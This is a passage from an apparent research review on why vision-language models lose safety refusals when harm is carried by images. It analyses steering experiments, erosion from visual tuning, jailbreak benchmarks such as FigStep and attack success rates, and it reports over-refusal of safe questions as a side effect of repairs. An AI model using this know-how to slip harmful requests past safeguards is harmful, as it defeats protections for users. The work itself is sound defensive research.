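| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 6 | 4 | 31.89 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68 | 8 | 18 | 31.79 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92 | 0 | 0 | 91.56 | 42.59 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 82 | 0 | 0 | 88.99 | 51.85 |

(The 0.01% can't be right as printed, since one request out of 972 is 0.10%.)

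The 68–92% figures in the first column are less impressive than they look, because $\tau$ is by definition large enough to make about half of such inputs flip. The contrast with the 0–18% in the next two columns is more useful, because it shows that not every disturbance to the hidden states makes the models refuse. But a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions will usually miss everything the model relies on, which weakens both this control and the one in the Tongji study. A harder test would push along another meaningful direction, such as the difference between questions about animals and questions about buildings.

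Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism learned from text persists and that harmful image inputs bypass it. The first conclusion holds for the last part of the mechanism, but forcing a model to refuse doesn't show why it didn't refuse on its own.

The team pushed late in each model, at layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA, 29 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT and 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. By then the model has done most of its processing, so the test shows that the remaining layers can turn a refusal signal into words, but not whether the earlier layers would produce that signal from a harmful picture. Zou and colleagues found that correcting only the last 10 layers left LLaVA's ASR high and that starting the correction in the middle layers worked best, which suggests that something important goes wrong before those last layers.

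The second half of the conclusion depends on the boundary. Only the direction comes from text, although the paper's summary describes the boundary as derived from text. The team estimated the boundary again for image inputs, because the push needed to trigger a refusal differs between text and image inputs. So they didn't test whether the text boundary remains valid with images.

Measuring each kind of input separately also changes what the fall from 91.56% to 42.59% means. Since $\tau$ is a push away from a harmless input of the same kind, the natural starting point for a harmful image input is the average harmless image input, which the team uses in its defence. If an image moves harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, the movement cancels out. The drop then shows that harmful and harmless image inputs lie closer together along this direction, relative to the push needed for a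 refusal. The ShiftDC probes gave a similar result. The Wuhan result therefore fits a failure to recognise harm at least as well as a failure to refuse it.

Their defence, MMAligner, trains the model to move harmful image inputs across the boundary. It scores each input $x$ by

$$\delta(x) = \big(h(x)-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\big)\cdot\hat r-\tau,$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average harmless image input. A negative score means that the input hasn't reached the boundary. Training penalises negative scores for harmful inputs, adds a milder penalty for going far past zero, and holds the hidden states of harmless inputs in place.

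With 200 pairs of training examples, refusals of held-out MM-SafetyBench requests rose from an average of 38% to 99.8%, and scores on a general benchmark fell by about 1%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples, the refusal rate was 67%. But these figures rely on a generous definition of refusal. The judge is told to count a reply as a refusal if it only describes the image, and in the paper's examples LLaVA-NeXT gives such replies after training. These replies are harmless, but they don't show that the model recognised anything wrong.

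In one of the comparison methods, the team trained only the projector and left the backbone frozen, and refusals still rose to an average of 71%. An unchanged backbone can evidently refuse many of these requests if the visual tokens reach it in a different form. The new projector may have made the harm easier to recognise, or it may have learned to add a refusal cue to suspicious images. We can't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

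### How Qwen3-VL fails when the text is harmless

Xiao, Cui and colleagues read 200 unsafe replies by Qwen3-VL-8B for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Half were replies to prompts from VLSBench, a dataset in which the picture is harmful and the text is not. The other half were replies to prompts from SIUO, in which the text and picture are each harmless but become risky together.

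In 37% of the cases, the reply ignored the risky part of the picture. One picture shows a woman holding a gun, and the user asks how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation. The model gives tips on clear communication and never mentions the gun. In the other 63%, the reply addressed the risky object but missed what it implied. In one of these, the user asks about swapping parts on "this mechanical item", and the model identifies a firearm, then gives general advice.

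The 37% fits ShiftDC, but the 63% doesn't fit the Tongji hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the model recognises the danger and still doesn't refuse. On the authors' reading, the model in the 63% of cases identified the object, such as a gun, but didn't recognise that a request about it may be dangerous. Both groups are therefore failures to recognise harm, since in the 37% the model didn't identify the object.

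The sample couldn't have shown many failures of the Tongji kind, because VLSBench counts a reply with a warning as safe. A harmful answer with a clear warning would normally not be among the failures. The sorting also relies on what the model wrote, and a model can detect a gun or a danger without mentioning it.

Xiao and colleagues paired each harmful picture with two prompts that had the same underlying intent, one openly harmful and one innocently worded, and compared the model's internal representations of the two versions. In a middle layer, the versions were close together on an axis for meaning but far apart on an axis for refusal, so explicit wording made a large difference to the model's tendency to refuse even when the picture was the same. Xiao and colleagues also report that harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text, while harmful visual tokens received only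 2.98% of the attention given to the image. These shares aren't directly comparable, because evenly spread attention would give one word in a 20-word prompt 5% and one visual token among several hundred well under 1%.

### Whether each account fits different inputs

If images made these requests look harmless in the way ShiftDC assumes, its correction should help with them. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it mostly didn't help. Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate went from 34.1% to 35.1% on VLSBench and from 46.7% to 42.5% on SIUO. On another set of harmless texts and pictures that are risky in combination, ASR rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. One possible reason is that a caption of a harmless picture gives ShiftDC no signal of harm. On FigStep, where a caption can repeat the harmful writing in the picture, ASR fell from 28.6% to 22.8%.

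Wei and colleagues compared the two corrections directly on explicit harm. On HADES with generated pictures, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR by only 10 points, compared with 65 for JRS-Rem, as one would expect if the model already recognised the harm and the problem arose at a later stage. For ShareGPT4V-7B, however, ShiftDC reduced ASR from 58.1% to 26.4% and JRS-Rem reduced it to 2.8%, so moving the hidden state towards "harmful" also had a large effect. Wei and colleagues ran the competing method, ShiftDC, themselves, and they estimated JRS-Rem's direction from HADES but ShiftDC's from other data, which may have favoured their own method.

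Both accounts may well be right, but for different inputs. When the text states the harm, the model has enough information to recognise it, and the Tongji interventions are reasonable evidence that an image can still block refusal in LLaVA. When the harm is in a picture, or arises only from the combination of picture and text, recognition often seems to fail first. Writing inside an image is probably an intermediate case, since a model may read the words correctly without treating them as it would the same words in a prompt.

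Even when a model fails to recognise harm, the failure may be only partial. Xiao and colleagues calculated the average difference in hidden states between harmful text that Qwen3-VL refused and risky image inputs that it answered, then added that difference to the hidden states of both risky and harmless image inputs. At layer 16, just before the layers that most directly control refusal, this increased the tendency to refuse much more for the risky inputs than for the harmless ones. The model must therefore have represented the two groups differently, although it had answered both. That difference may not reflect harm, because the risky inputs came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from ordinary visual questions, and the researchers chose the layer partly because the two groups responded differently there.

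Overcautious refusals would make a better test. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about how to "shoot" a photo but answers a harmful request with an image attached. If the image stops the model from recognising harm, the model should represent the harmful request internally as less harmful than the photo question. If the image stops the model from refusing, the model should still represent the request as harmful, and the two representations should differ mainly along the direction from refusal to answering. None of these teams made this comparison.

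## Erosion of the backbone's refusals by visual instruction tuning

An image can only block a refusal mechanism that still works. According to the erosion explanation, visual instruction tuning has already weakened that mechanism before anyone attaches an image. Strictly defined, erosion is the same as plain-text loss. If $A(T)$ is the share of the harmful text requests $T$ that a model answers, its size is

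$$E = A_{\text{VLM}}(T) - A_{\text{backbone}}(T).$$

A positive $E$ means that the VLM refuses less than its backbone did. Both models have to get the same words in the same template, with no image, not even a blank one. Several studies cited as evidence of erosion don't meet this condition.

### From text fine-tuning to the Renmin claim

The idea came from work on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that safety-trained models became less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with no malicious content. One of these datasets was LLaVA-Visual-Instruct, the instruction data of the original LLaVA.

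The training objective shows how this can happen. Fine-tuning looks for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the answer the model should learn. If the dataset has no harmful requests, no term in the sum penalises a change that makes the model refuse them less. The weights that describe a photograph also handle requests for help with a crime, so training on the first can disturb the second. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes: the model may forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may pull against training it to be harmless. The damage from harmless data was smaller than the damage from a few deliberately harmful examples.

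Li and colleagues at Renmin University of China extended the idea to VLMs, claiming that tuning more of the backbone weakens its alignment more. They based this on two comparisons from their tests with related photographs. MiniGPT-v2, whose backbone they describe as tuned with LoRA, gave more harmful answers than MiniGPT-4, which keeps the same backbone frozen. The fully tuned LLaVA-1.5 also gave more harmful answers than the version tuned with LoRA.

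But these are results with images, so they combine erosion with whatever the image does. The study's own figures allow the two to be separated. A VLM's total loss is the sum of its erosion and the further change when the image arrives:

$$A_{\text{VLM}}(I,T)-A_{\text{backbone}}(T) = E + \big[A_{\text{VLM}}(I,T)-A_{\text{VLM}}(T)\big].$$

The table applies this to the 750 HADES instructions with related photographs, in percentage points.

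| Model | Part of the backbone tuned | Total loss | Change on text alone ($E$) | Change from adding the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | All | 39.2 | −2.8 | 42.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | Small added matrices | 33.9 | −2.3 | 36.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Small added matrices | 43.7 | 8.5 | 35.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 23.3 | 2.7 | 20.7 |

Only MiniGPT-v2 shows clear erosion, which accounts for about a fifth of that model's total loss. MiniGPT-4's 2.7 points can't be erosion, since nothing in its backbone changed. The fully tuned version of LLaVA gave harmful answers to slightly fewer text requests than the other version (196 against 200). Li and colleagues note that the models' safety on text alone stays close to that of their backbones. So the data don't support the claim that tuning more parameters causes more erosion, at least as defined here, but they don't rule out that heavier tuning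 makes a model more vulnerable to images.

### Backbone and VLM on identical text

Zong and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh and EPFL, ran the clearest direct test. They gave the same text-only prompts to three backbones and to the VLMs built from them. They set the sampling temperature to 0 to make the replies reproducible, and scored them using their list of refusal phrases. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 after removing harmful examples from its data, and the "cleaned" rows below show the results. All figures are percentages of requests answered.

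| Model | AdvBench (harmful) | XSTest, unsafe questions | XSTest, safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B** | 3.3 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.6 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned | 5.8 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned, LoRA | 6.0 | 21.5 | 88.0 |
| **Vicuna-13B** | 0.4 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 4.4 | 14.5 | 86.0 |
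| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned | 1.7 | 6.5 | 83.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned, LoRA | 1.0 | 10.5 | 84.8 |
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | 0.0 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

Every VLM answers more harmful text prompts than its backbone, so erosion does occur in these models. But for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AdvBench, the rise from 3.28% to 6.45% is only about 16 more answers on roughly 500 prompts. The increase on XSTest's unsafe questions, from 19 to 53 out of 200, is much harder to attribute to chance. MiniGPT-v2 shows the largest change, from 0% to 19.04% on AdvBench, though some of that may be an artefact of the phrase list, which also counts muddled replies as answers.

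The last column matters as much as the others. The tuned models also answer more of the safe questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers to safe questions rose by 17.2 points and answers to unsafe ones by 17.0. One can check whether the model got worse at telling the two apart with a standard measure from psychology,

$$d' = z(\text{share of safe questions answered}) - z(\text{share of unsafe questions answered}),$$

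where $z$ turns a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. A model that answered both kinds equally often would score 0. From Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B, $d'$ goes from 1.95 to 1.98. In the 13-billion-parameter pair it goes from 2.28 to 2.33, and from Llama-2 to MiniGPT-v2 it falls slightly, from 2.36 to 2.19. On these questions, then, tuning hardly changed the models' ability to separate safe from unsafe requests, and mainly made them readier to answer both. That fits later reports that harmless training data can bring refusals back, though 450 questions are a thin basis for a general conclusion.

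### Harmful examples in the training data

Zong and colleagues tested the assumption that the instruction data were harmless by running the classifier Llama Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training set. It flagged 247 examples, including sexual content, insults aimed at religions and public figures, drug abuse, and prompts meant to get around a chatbot's rules. Such material got in because much of the text in these datasets comes from other language models or from users' shared conversations with them.

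Those 247 examples make up less than 0.04% of the data, but removing them undid about a fifth of the erosion on AdvBench and a quarter of it on XSTest for the fully tuned 7-billion-parameter model. For the LoRA version, it undid 63% and 44%, respectively. So harmful examples explain only part of the erosion. The study's abstract attributes the problem to harmful data as well as forgetting, and readers could easily conclude from it that cleaning the data helped more than it did.

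Contrary to what the Renmin claim predicts, the LoRA models were less safe before cleaning than the fully tuned ones in all six comparisons on harmful text, counting a version of AdvBench that adds pressure to comply. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a little data, including bad data, and the gap did mostly disappear after cleaning. The amount of backbone that training changes evidently matters less than what the model learns from the data.

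Llama Guard may also have missed harmful examples, which could explain the rest of the erosion. A South Korean group tried to find out by filtering more strictly.

### The KAIST experiments

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a VLM from Llama-2-7B-Chat with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Before training, they removed from the data every example whose text a newer version of Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, and every image that an explicit-image detector flagged. They tested the model on harmful text every 400 training steps, and the share of harmful answers still rose as training went on.

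| Test (text only) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR (%) | After visual training, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | 6.5 | 26.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 10.9 | 58.1 |
| Reported average | 10.4 | 54.4 |

The reported average appears to weight the two tests by number of prompts, so WildJailbreak contributes almost nine tenths of it. WildJailbreak focuses on prompts that use tricks to get past refusals, so the jump from 10.4% to 54.4% mostly shows that the VLM had become easier to trick. The 20-point rise on SorryBench is probably closer to what happens with plain requests. That rise is still large, and it happened with filtered data, so obviously harmful examples can't be the main cause. But the study has no version of the same model trained on unfiltered data, so it doesn't show how much the filtering helped.

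The average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after visual training. This suggests that the training damaged refusals specifically rather than the model's abilities in general. However, Zong and colleagues measured a decline in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 55.5 to 49.0 on a combined score for knowledge and helpfulness, so whether other abilities are preserved may depend on the backbone or the test.

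Lee and colleagues also asked where in the network the damage occurs. Earlier text-only research had identified layers 6 to 14 of such models as important for refusing harmful requests. They gave the backbone and the VLM the same harmful questions and compared their hidden states. In the early layers, the hidden states were almost identical, with cosine similarities near 1. Similarity fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Because the deepest layers had changed most, similarity alone couldn't show that the middle layers were responsible, so the team repeated the training with different layers frozen.

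| Layers frozen during tuning | ASR, text only (%) | ASR, with images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 |

This evidence comes from intervening in training, which few studies in this literature do. It shows that which weights change matters more than how many. Protecting nine middle layers reduced the erosion, while protecting the top seventeen did not improve safety and lowered the model's performance on visual tasks by 16 points.

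The paper's main results list the fully tuned model at 54.4%, not 58.6%. The 58.6% and 97.3% figures are nearly the same as its results for a VLM built on Vicuna, so they may have been copied from the wrong row. With either baseline, freezing layers 6 to 14 recovered only about a third of the lost text safety. Some of the damage must arise elsewhere, or the frozen layers must receive altered inputs from the layers below them. The effect was smaller with Vicuna as the backbone, where ASR on text fell from 58.7% to 47.6%.

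### Merging a safe model with a capable one

Joint training on visual tasks and safety examples didn't restore text safety, so Lee and colleagues tried combining finished models. They fine-tuned one copy of their VLM on VLGuard and another on conversations about pictures. The safety copy gave harmful answers only 0.7% of the time on both text and images, but it refused 73.2% of XSTest's safe questions. It also scored 2% on a benchmark of two-choice questions about pictures, where guessing gives 50%, which suggests that it rarely answered in a usable form.

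They then averaged the two copies weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, a weight that is 0.10 in the safety copy and 0.20 in the chat copy becomes $0.4\times0.10+0.6\times0.20=0.16$. The merged model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of text requests and 0.7% of requests with images. Its average on visual tasks recovered to 61.6%, close to the 64.3% before safety training.

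That repair is impressive, but the team chose $\alpha$ using the same benchmarks on which it reports the results, and with Vicuna as the backbone the merged model scored only 49.4% on visual tasks, against 61.9% for the chat copy. The result also provides little evidence about what caused the erosion, because both copies started from the VLM whose refusals had already weakened, and the safety copy learned to refuse again from new examples. Averaging the VLM with its untouched backbone would have better tested whether the old refusals could be restored.

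### A study that always included an image

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three VLMs with their backbones: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat-7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat-7B. The team used 40 harmful questions from eight categories, both plain and combined with four jailbreak prompts. They labelled all 1,800 replies by hand rather than using a phrase list or a judge model.

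All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA's rate was 6 percentage points above Vicuna's on the plain questions and 27.5 points above it with the jailbreak prompts. Six points on 40 questions is only two or three answers, so the first difference is much weaker evidence than the second. The labelling was also somewhat subjective. On a sample of 100 replies, the annotators' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

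Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting during visual tuning, but their VLMs always received an image, with a white square used to simulate text-only input. For LLaVA-1.5 this is a poor substitute, because a blank image doubled the model's harmful answers in the Renmin test. In Pantazopoulos and colleagues' own study, too, when a jailbreak prompt was present, the white square led to more harmful answers than a relevant photograph did. The results show that these VLMs were less safe in use than their backbones, but not how much of the difference was due to erosion.

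### How much erosion there is in LLaVA-1.5

Many groups have tested Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone, so we can see how much the estimates for a single pair of models differ.

| Text-only test | Vicuna-7B, answered (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered (%) | Erosion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 28.9 | 26.1 | −2.8 |
| AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 9.5 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
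| SorryBench and WildJailbreak | 11.6 | 58.7 | 47.1 |

(The last row is from the KAIST study, which reports identical figures for its own Vicuna-based VLM and for the released LLaVA-1.5. They may be the same model, in which case its training data were not filtered.)

Estimates of this erosion range from none to 47 points. In *PolyJailbreak*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that LLaVA refused text-only prompts less often than Vicuna, and argued that a frozen backbone keeps its text refusals.

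Part of the spread must come from scoring, since the rows use a judge model, a phrase list and a safety classifier. The prompts probably matter more. AdvBench consists of blunt requests that Vicuna refuses firmly, so a moderate weakening rarely changes the outcome. XSTest has more questions near the borderline, and WildJailbreak pushes models towards it. If so, erosion reduces the margin by which a model refuses, and the reduction shows only on requests where the margin was already small. HADES fits this explanation less well, because Vicuna answered 29% of its requests and many of the others should have been close to the borderline. LLaVA may have given shorter replies that the judge rated as less harmful, but nobody has checked this.

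This also helps explain why the Chinese Academy of Sciences team found that text safety survives tuning while others report severe damage. Erosion can go undetected when a test uses only plain, clearly harmful requests, yet show up in a more demanding test.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

All of these backbone comparisons involve models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer VLMs often refuse harmful text requests reliably, which limits how much their refusals can have eroded. If a VLM refuses 97% of a set of requests, its backbone refused at most 100%, so erosion on that set is at most 3 percentage points.

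Six of the ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* come from text-only backbones. Their refusal rates on harmful text imply that adapting them to vision lowered those rates by at most 2.2 points (Qwen3-VL-32B) to 14.4 points (Qwen3-VL-2B). These six refused 92.4% of the harmful text on average, compared with 93.0% for the four models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal. If adapting a text model regularly did serious damage to its text refusals, we might expect a wider gap between the groups.

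This is less reassuring because the study filtered out many of the requests that tuning might have led the models to answer. The ceilings apply only to the requests that remained.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases of commercial and open models but also doesn't compare VLMs with their backbones. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 26% of text-only prompts and 27% of prompts with images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20% and 19%. Pixtral Large gave harmful responses to 60% of text-only prompts and a smaller share of prompts with images. Visual tuning might have caused its high rate on text, or its backbone, Mistral Large 2, might have been just as compliant. Telling which would require testing Mistral Large 2 on the same prompts.

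For open families such as Qwen3-VL, whose text-only relatives are public, the experiment would be easy to run. It would need to include both borderline and overtly harmful requests. Researchers should also check which version of the language model the developer started from, because if safety training came only after vision was added, there were no earlier refusals to erode.

### Why erosion cannot be the whole cause

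A finished VLM has one set of weights, so a difference in weights can't explain why it refuses a request as text but answers the same request when the harmful content moves into a picture. The paired refusal rates from Wuhan and the last column of the decomposition above are both comparisons of this kind. Erosion may lower a model's baseline refusal rate, but something about the image has to account for the further drop.

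Repairing the text refusals separately gives a second line of evidence. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples. They mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples from the model's training data to keep it from refusing everything. They compared this with fine-tuning on VLGuard, which includes pictures.

| Harmful requests answered (%) | Original LLaVA | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
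|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, text only | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard, unsafe instruction with safe image | 87.5 | 85.1 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard, unsafe image | 72.6 | 56.6 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

After the text-only training, the model refused every AdvBench request, more than Vicuna did before visual tuning. The erosion was gone by that test, but the model still answered 85% of the unsafe instructions that came with a harmless picture. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with another backbone, Tulu-2. Training on text-only preferences for safe replies cut harmful answers to text from 64.7% to 40.9%, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% with images.

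In the test by Hu and colleagues, however, text-only training made the same LLaVA model almost perfectly safe on VLSafe. VLSafe's questions state the harm, whereas VLGuard's unsafe instructions refer to what the picture shows, which may make them harder to recognise as unsafe from the words alone. The amount and kind of safety text also differed. Still, a model can regain its text refusals and remain unsafe with many kinds of image, so the loss of text refusals and the lack of safety with images are at least partly separate problems.

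### Llama 3.2-Vision and the frozen backbone

A frozen backbone gives the cleanest test of this explanation, and Llama-3.2-Vision is the most useful case because it is a full commercial product with substantial safety training. Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), states that the company updated the image encoder while training the vision adapter but intentionally did not update the language model's parameters. It describes the vision models as drop-in replacements for the text-only Llama 3.1.

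*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the training of an earlier, experimental version in more detail. Meta trained the adapter on 6 billion image-text pairs while it was attached to the pretrained language model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse. Before fine-tuning the adapter on conversations, Meta swapped in the weights of the instruction-tuned model and kept those frozen too. The model had therefore learned to refuse from text alone, and visual training could not overwrite those refusals.

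The announcement's description of the later rounds of preference training doesn't repeat that the parameters were frozen. Its claim that the text abilities stay intact implies that they stayed frozen, and anyone can check this by comparing the two sets of public weights.

The adapter's cross-attention layers add something to the hidden state $h$ of each text token:

$$h' = h + \text{CrossAttention}(h, V),$$

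where $V$ stands for the vectors from the image encoder. Without an image the added term drops out and the model computes what Llama 3.1 would. Its erosion on text is then zero by construction. Even so, its refusal rate fell by 27 points in the Wuhan test when the harm moved into the image (about 15 in the same team's later run). None of that can come from changes to the backbone.

Meta also says it added safety data after training the adapter. If those data included pictures, as seems likely for a vision model, the loss is what remained after Meta tried to prevent it.

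The fixed-weights argument does not rule out one version of the erosion idea. LLaVA's tuning data pair hundreds of thousands of pictures with helpful answers, so the backbone might learn to answer whenever a picture is present. Its refusals on plain text would stay intact, so a text-only comparison would not reveal that tuning had changed the weights that affect refusals when a picture is present. The gap between MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 with images is compatible with this, as is the slightly larger loss in the fully tuned LLaVA.

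A frozen backbone can't learn such a rule, but the adapter could learn to produce outputs that make the model more likely to answer. These outputs would change the language model's hidden states, which would look like a representation shift. So even though visual training can't erode a frozen backbone, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the image.

Developers can now add vision to very large language models without retraining the backbone. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), an adapter with about 50 million parameters, less than 0.01% of the model's size, was enough to give a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model strong visual abilities. The model scored 71.4% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The adapter's output enters the model nearly at right angles to the text tokens and merges with them in later layers. Running HADES or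 MM-SafetyBench on such a model, with and without the pictures, would measure how images affect refusals in a modern backbone that visual training has not changed.

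## Refusals erased by tuning, or outweighed by a habit of answering

Visual instruction tuning trains a model on hundreds of thousands of answers and almost no refusals. This may erase the model's ability to refuse, or it may leave that ability in place but add a habit of answering that usually outweighs it. The user gets an answer either way, but the amount of new data needed to restore safety should differ between the two cases.

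Suppose a model refuses a request $x$ whenever its tendency to refuse, $r$, exceeds its tendency to comply, $c$, so that the margin

$$m(x) = r(x) - c(x)$$

is positive. Say a harmful request starts with $r=6$ and $c=4$, a margin of 2, and a harmless one with $r=1$ and $c=5$, a margin of −4. A habit of answering adds 3 to $c$ for both. The margins become −1 and −7, and the model answers both requests. Training that takes 2 off the habit brings the harmful request back to 1 and leaves the harmless one safely at −5. Erasure instead lowers $r$ for the harmful request, say from 6 to 1, which gives margins of −3 and −4. Any general push that restores this refusal now brings the model close to refusing the harmless request too.

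If tuning has only outweighed refusal, then, a few examples should restore it, and they don't need to show anything harmful. If tuning has erased refusal, the model has to learn again which requests are harmful, and should need about as many examples as a model that never had safety training. The saving is

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{tuned}}}{n_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where each $n$ is the number of examples the model needs to reach a given refusal rate on harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Erasure predicts a value near 0, and a mere habit a value near 1.

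### Changing a safety dataset one attribute at a time

In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025), Wang, Guan and colleagues asked what a VLM learns from a safety dataset. They started with VLGuard's training set, which has 977 examples with unsafe images and 1,023 conversations that each pair a safe image with a harmless and a harmful question. They added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and used LoRA to tune already trained models on the mixture. Then they changed one attribute at a time. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

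| Safety data | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | FigStep, ASR | XSTest, safe questions answered | XSTest, unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.37 | 100.00 | 92.0 | 75.5 |
| VLGuard | 0.18 | 0.00 | 77.2 | 96.5 |
| Conversations split into single questions | 0.18 | 0.00 | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Harmless questions removed | 0.18 | 0.00 | 76.8 | 96.0 |
| Images replaced with random harmless ones | 0.18 | 0.00 | 79.2 | 93.0 |
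| One fixed refusal sentence, no reasons | 0.12 | 0.00 | 70.8 | 99.0 |
| Generic reasons for refusing | 0.12 | 0.00 | 78.0 | 98.0 |
| VLGuard without the ordinary examples | 0.05 | 0.00 | 52.0 | 99.0 |

An ASR of 0.18% means the model answered three of 1,680 requests. Replacing the harmful pictures in its training data with harmless ones made no difference, though it should have weakened its refusals if the model had learned to refuse from those pictures. The other three models gave similar results, except that the Llama-3 version of LLaVA-NeXT still answered 38.4% of FigStep after training with replaced images. The largest change came from leaving out the ordinary examples. Refusals then made up about two thirds of the data, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered barely half of XSTest's safe questions.

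Every variant scored so close to zero on the two attack tests that the results cannot show which variant taught the model more. Each variant also kept most of the original dataset, so a model that lost one source of information about harm could rely on the others.

### Refusals of harmless medical questions

The next experiment used no harmful content. The team took 2,000 examples from LLaVA-Med, a set of conversations about biomedical images, and replaced one answer in each with a plain refusal. They then added 5,000 ordinary examples, so refusals made up 28.57% of the data. In the edited conversations, they scored the model only on the words of the refusal and left out the marker that ends a reply, so the model could go on to give its own reason.

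| Model | MM-SafetyBench, ASR before → after (%) | FigStep, ASR before → after (%) | XSTest, safe questions answered (%) | XSTest, unsafe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.37 → 5.60 | 100.00 → 0.20 | 92.0 → 90.4 | 75.5 → 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.80 → 1.79 | 99.80 → 0.00 | 90.0 → 90.4 | 84.5 → 90.5 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.51 → 3.57 | 99.60 → 3.20 | 95.2 → 89.2 | 41.5 → 67.0 |
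| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 99.88 → 2.61 | 100.00 → 0.00 | 94.8 → 91.2 | 58.5 → 65.5 |

Training these models to refuse questions about medical images made them refuse nearly everything on the two attack tests, but had a much smaller effect on plain text. Zong and colleagues' text-only safety training restored LLaVA's refusals on text but few of its refusals on prompts with pictures. Together, these results support the idea that LLaVA learned to answer whenever a picture is present.

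Wang and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B five times with increasing numbers of refusals to see how many it takes to lower the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR fell at smaller shares of refusals on MM-SafetyBench than on FigStep, and a share of 28.57% was enough to lower both. They also mixed refusals into the full instruction tuning, starting from Vicuna. With refusals equal to 2% of the ordinary data, the ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 58.93%, and with 5% it was 60.12%. On FigStep, it stayed above 99% in both cases.

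Two percent of that dataset is about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as in the smaller experiment, so the raw number of refusals cannot be what matters. The team's explanation is that refusals' share of the data matters. That may be right, but raising the share from 2% to 5% didn't help, and the two kinds of run also differed in their starting point, in which weights they trained, and in whether the model saw the data once or three times.

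The repair also made the models refuse some harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 prompts from each of three sets of ordinary visual questions. The 7-billion-parameter model still answered 99.9% of the prompts from LLaVA-1.5's own instruction data and 98.7% of those from the original LLaVA's data. On the third set, MMInstruct, its answer rate fell from 100% to 88.4%, and the larger model's fell to 85.9%. The researchers think this drop occurred because the medical data contain many requests to describe an image, so the models learned to refuse similar requests elsewhere.

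### Was the alignment only obscured?

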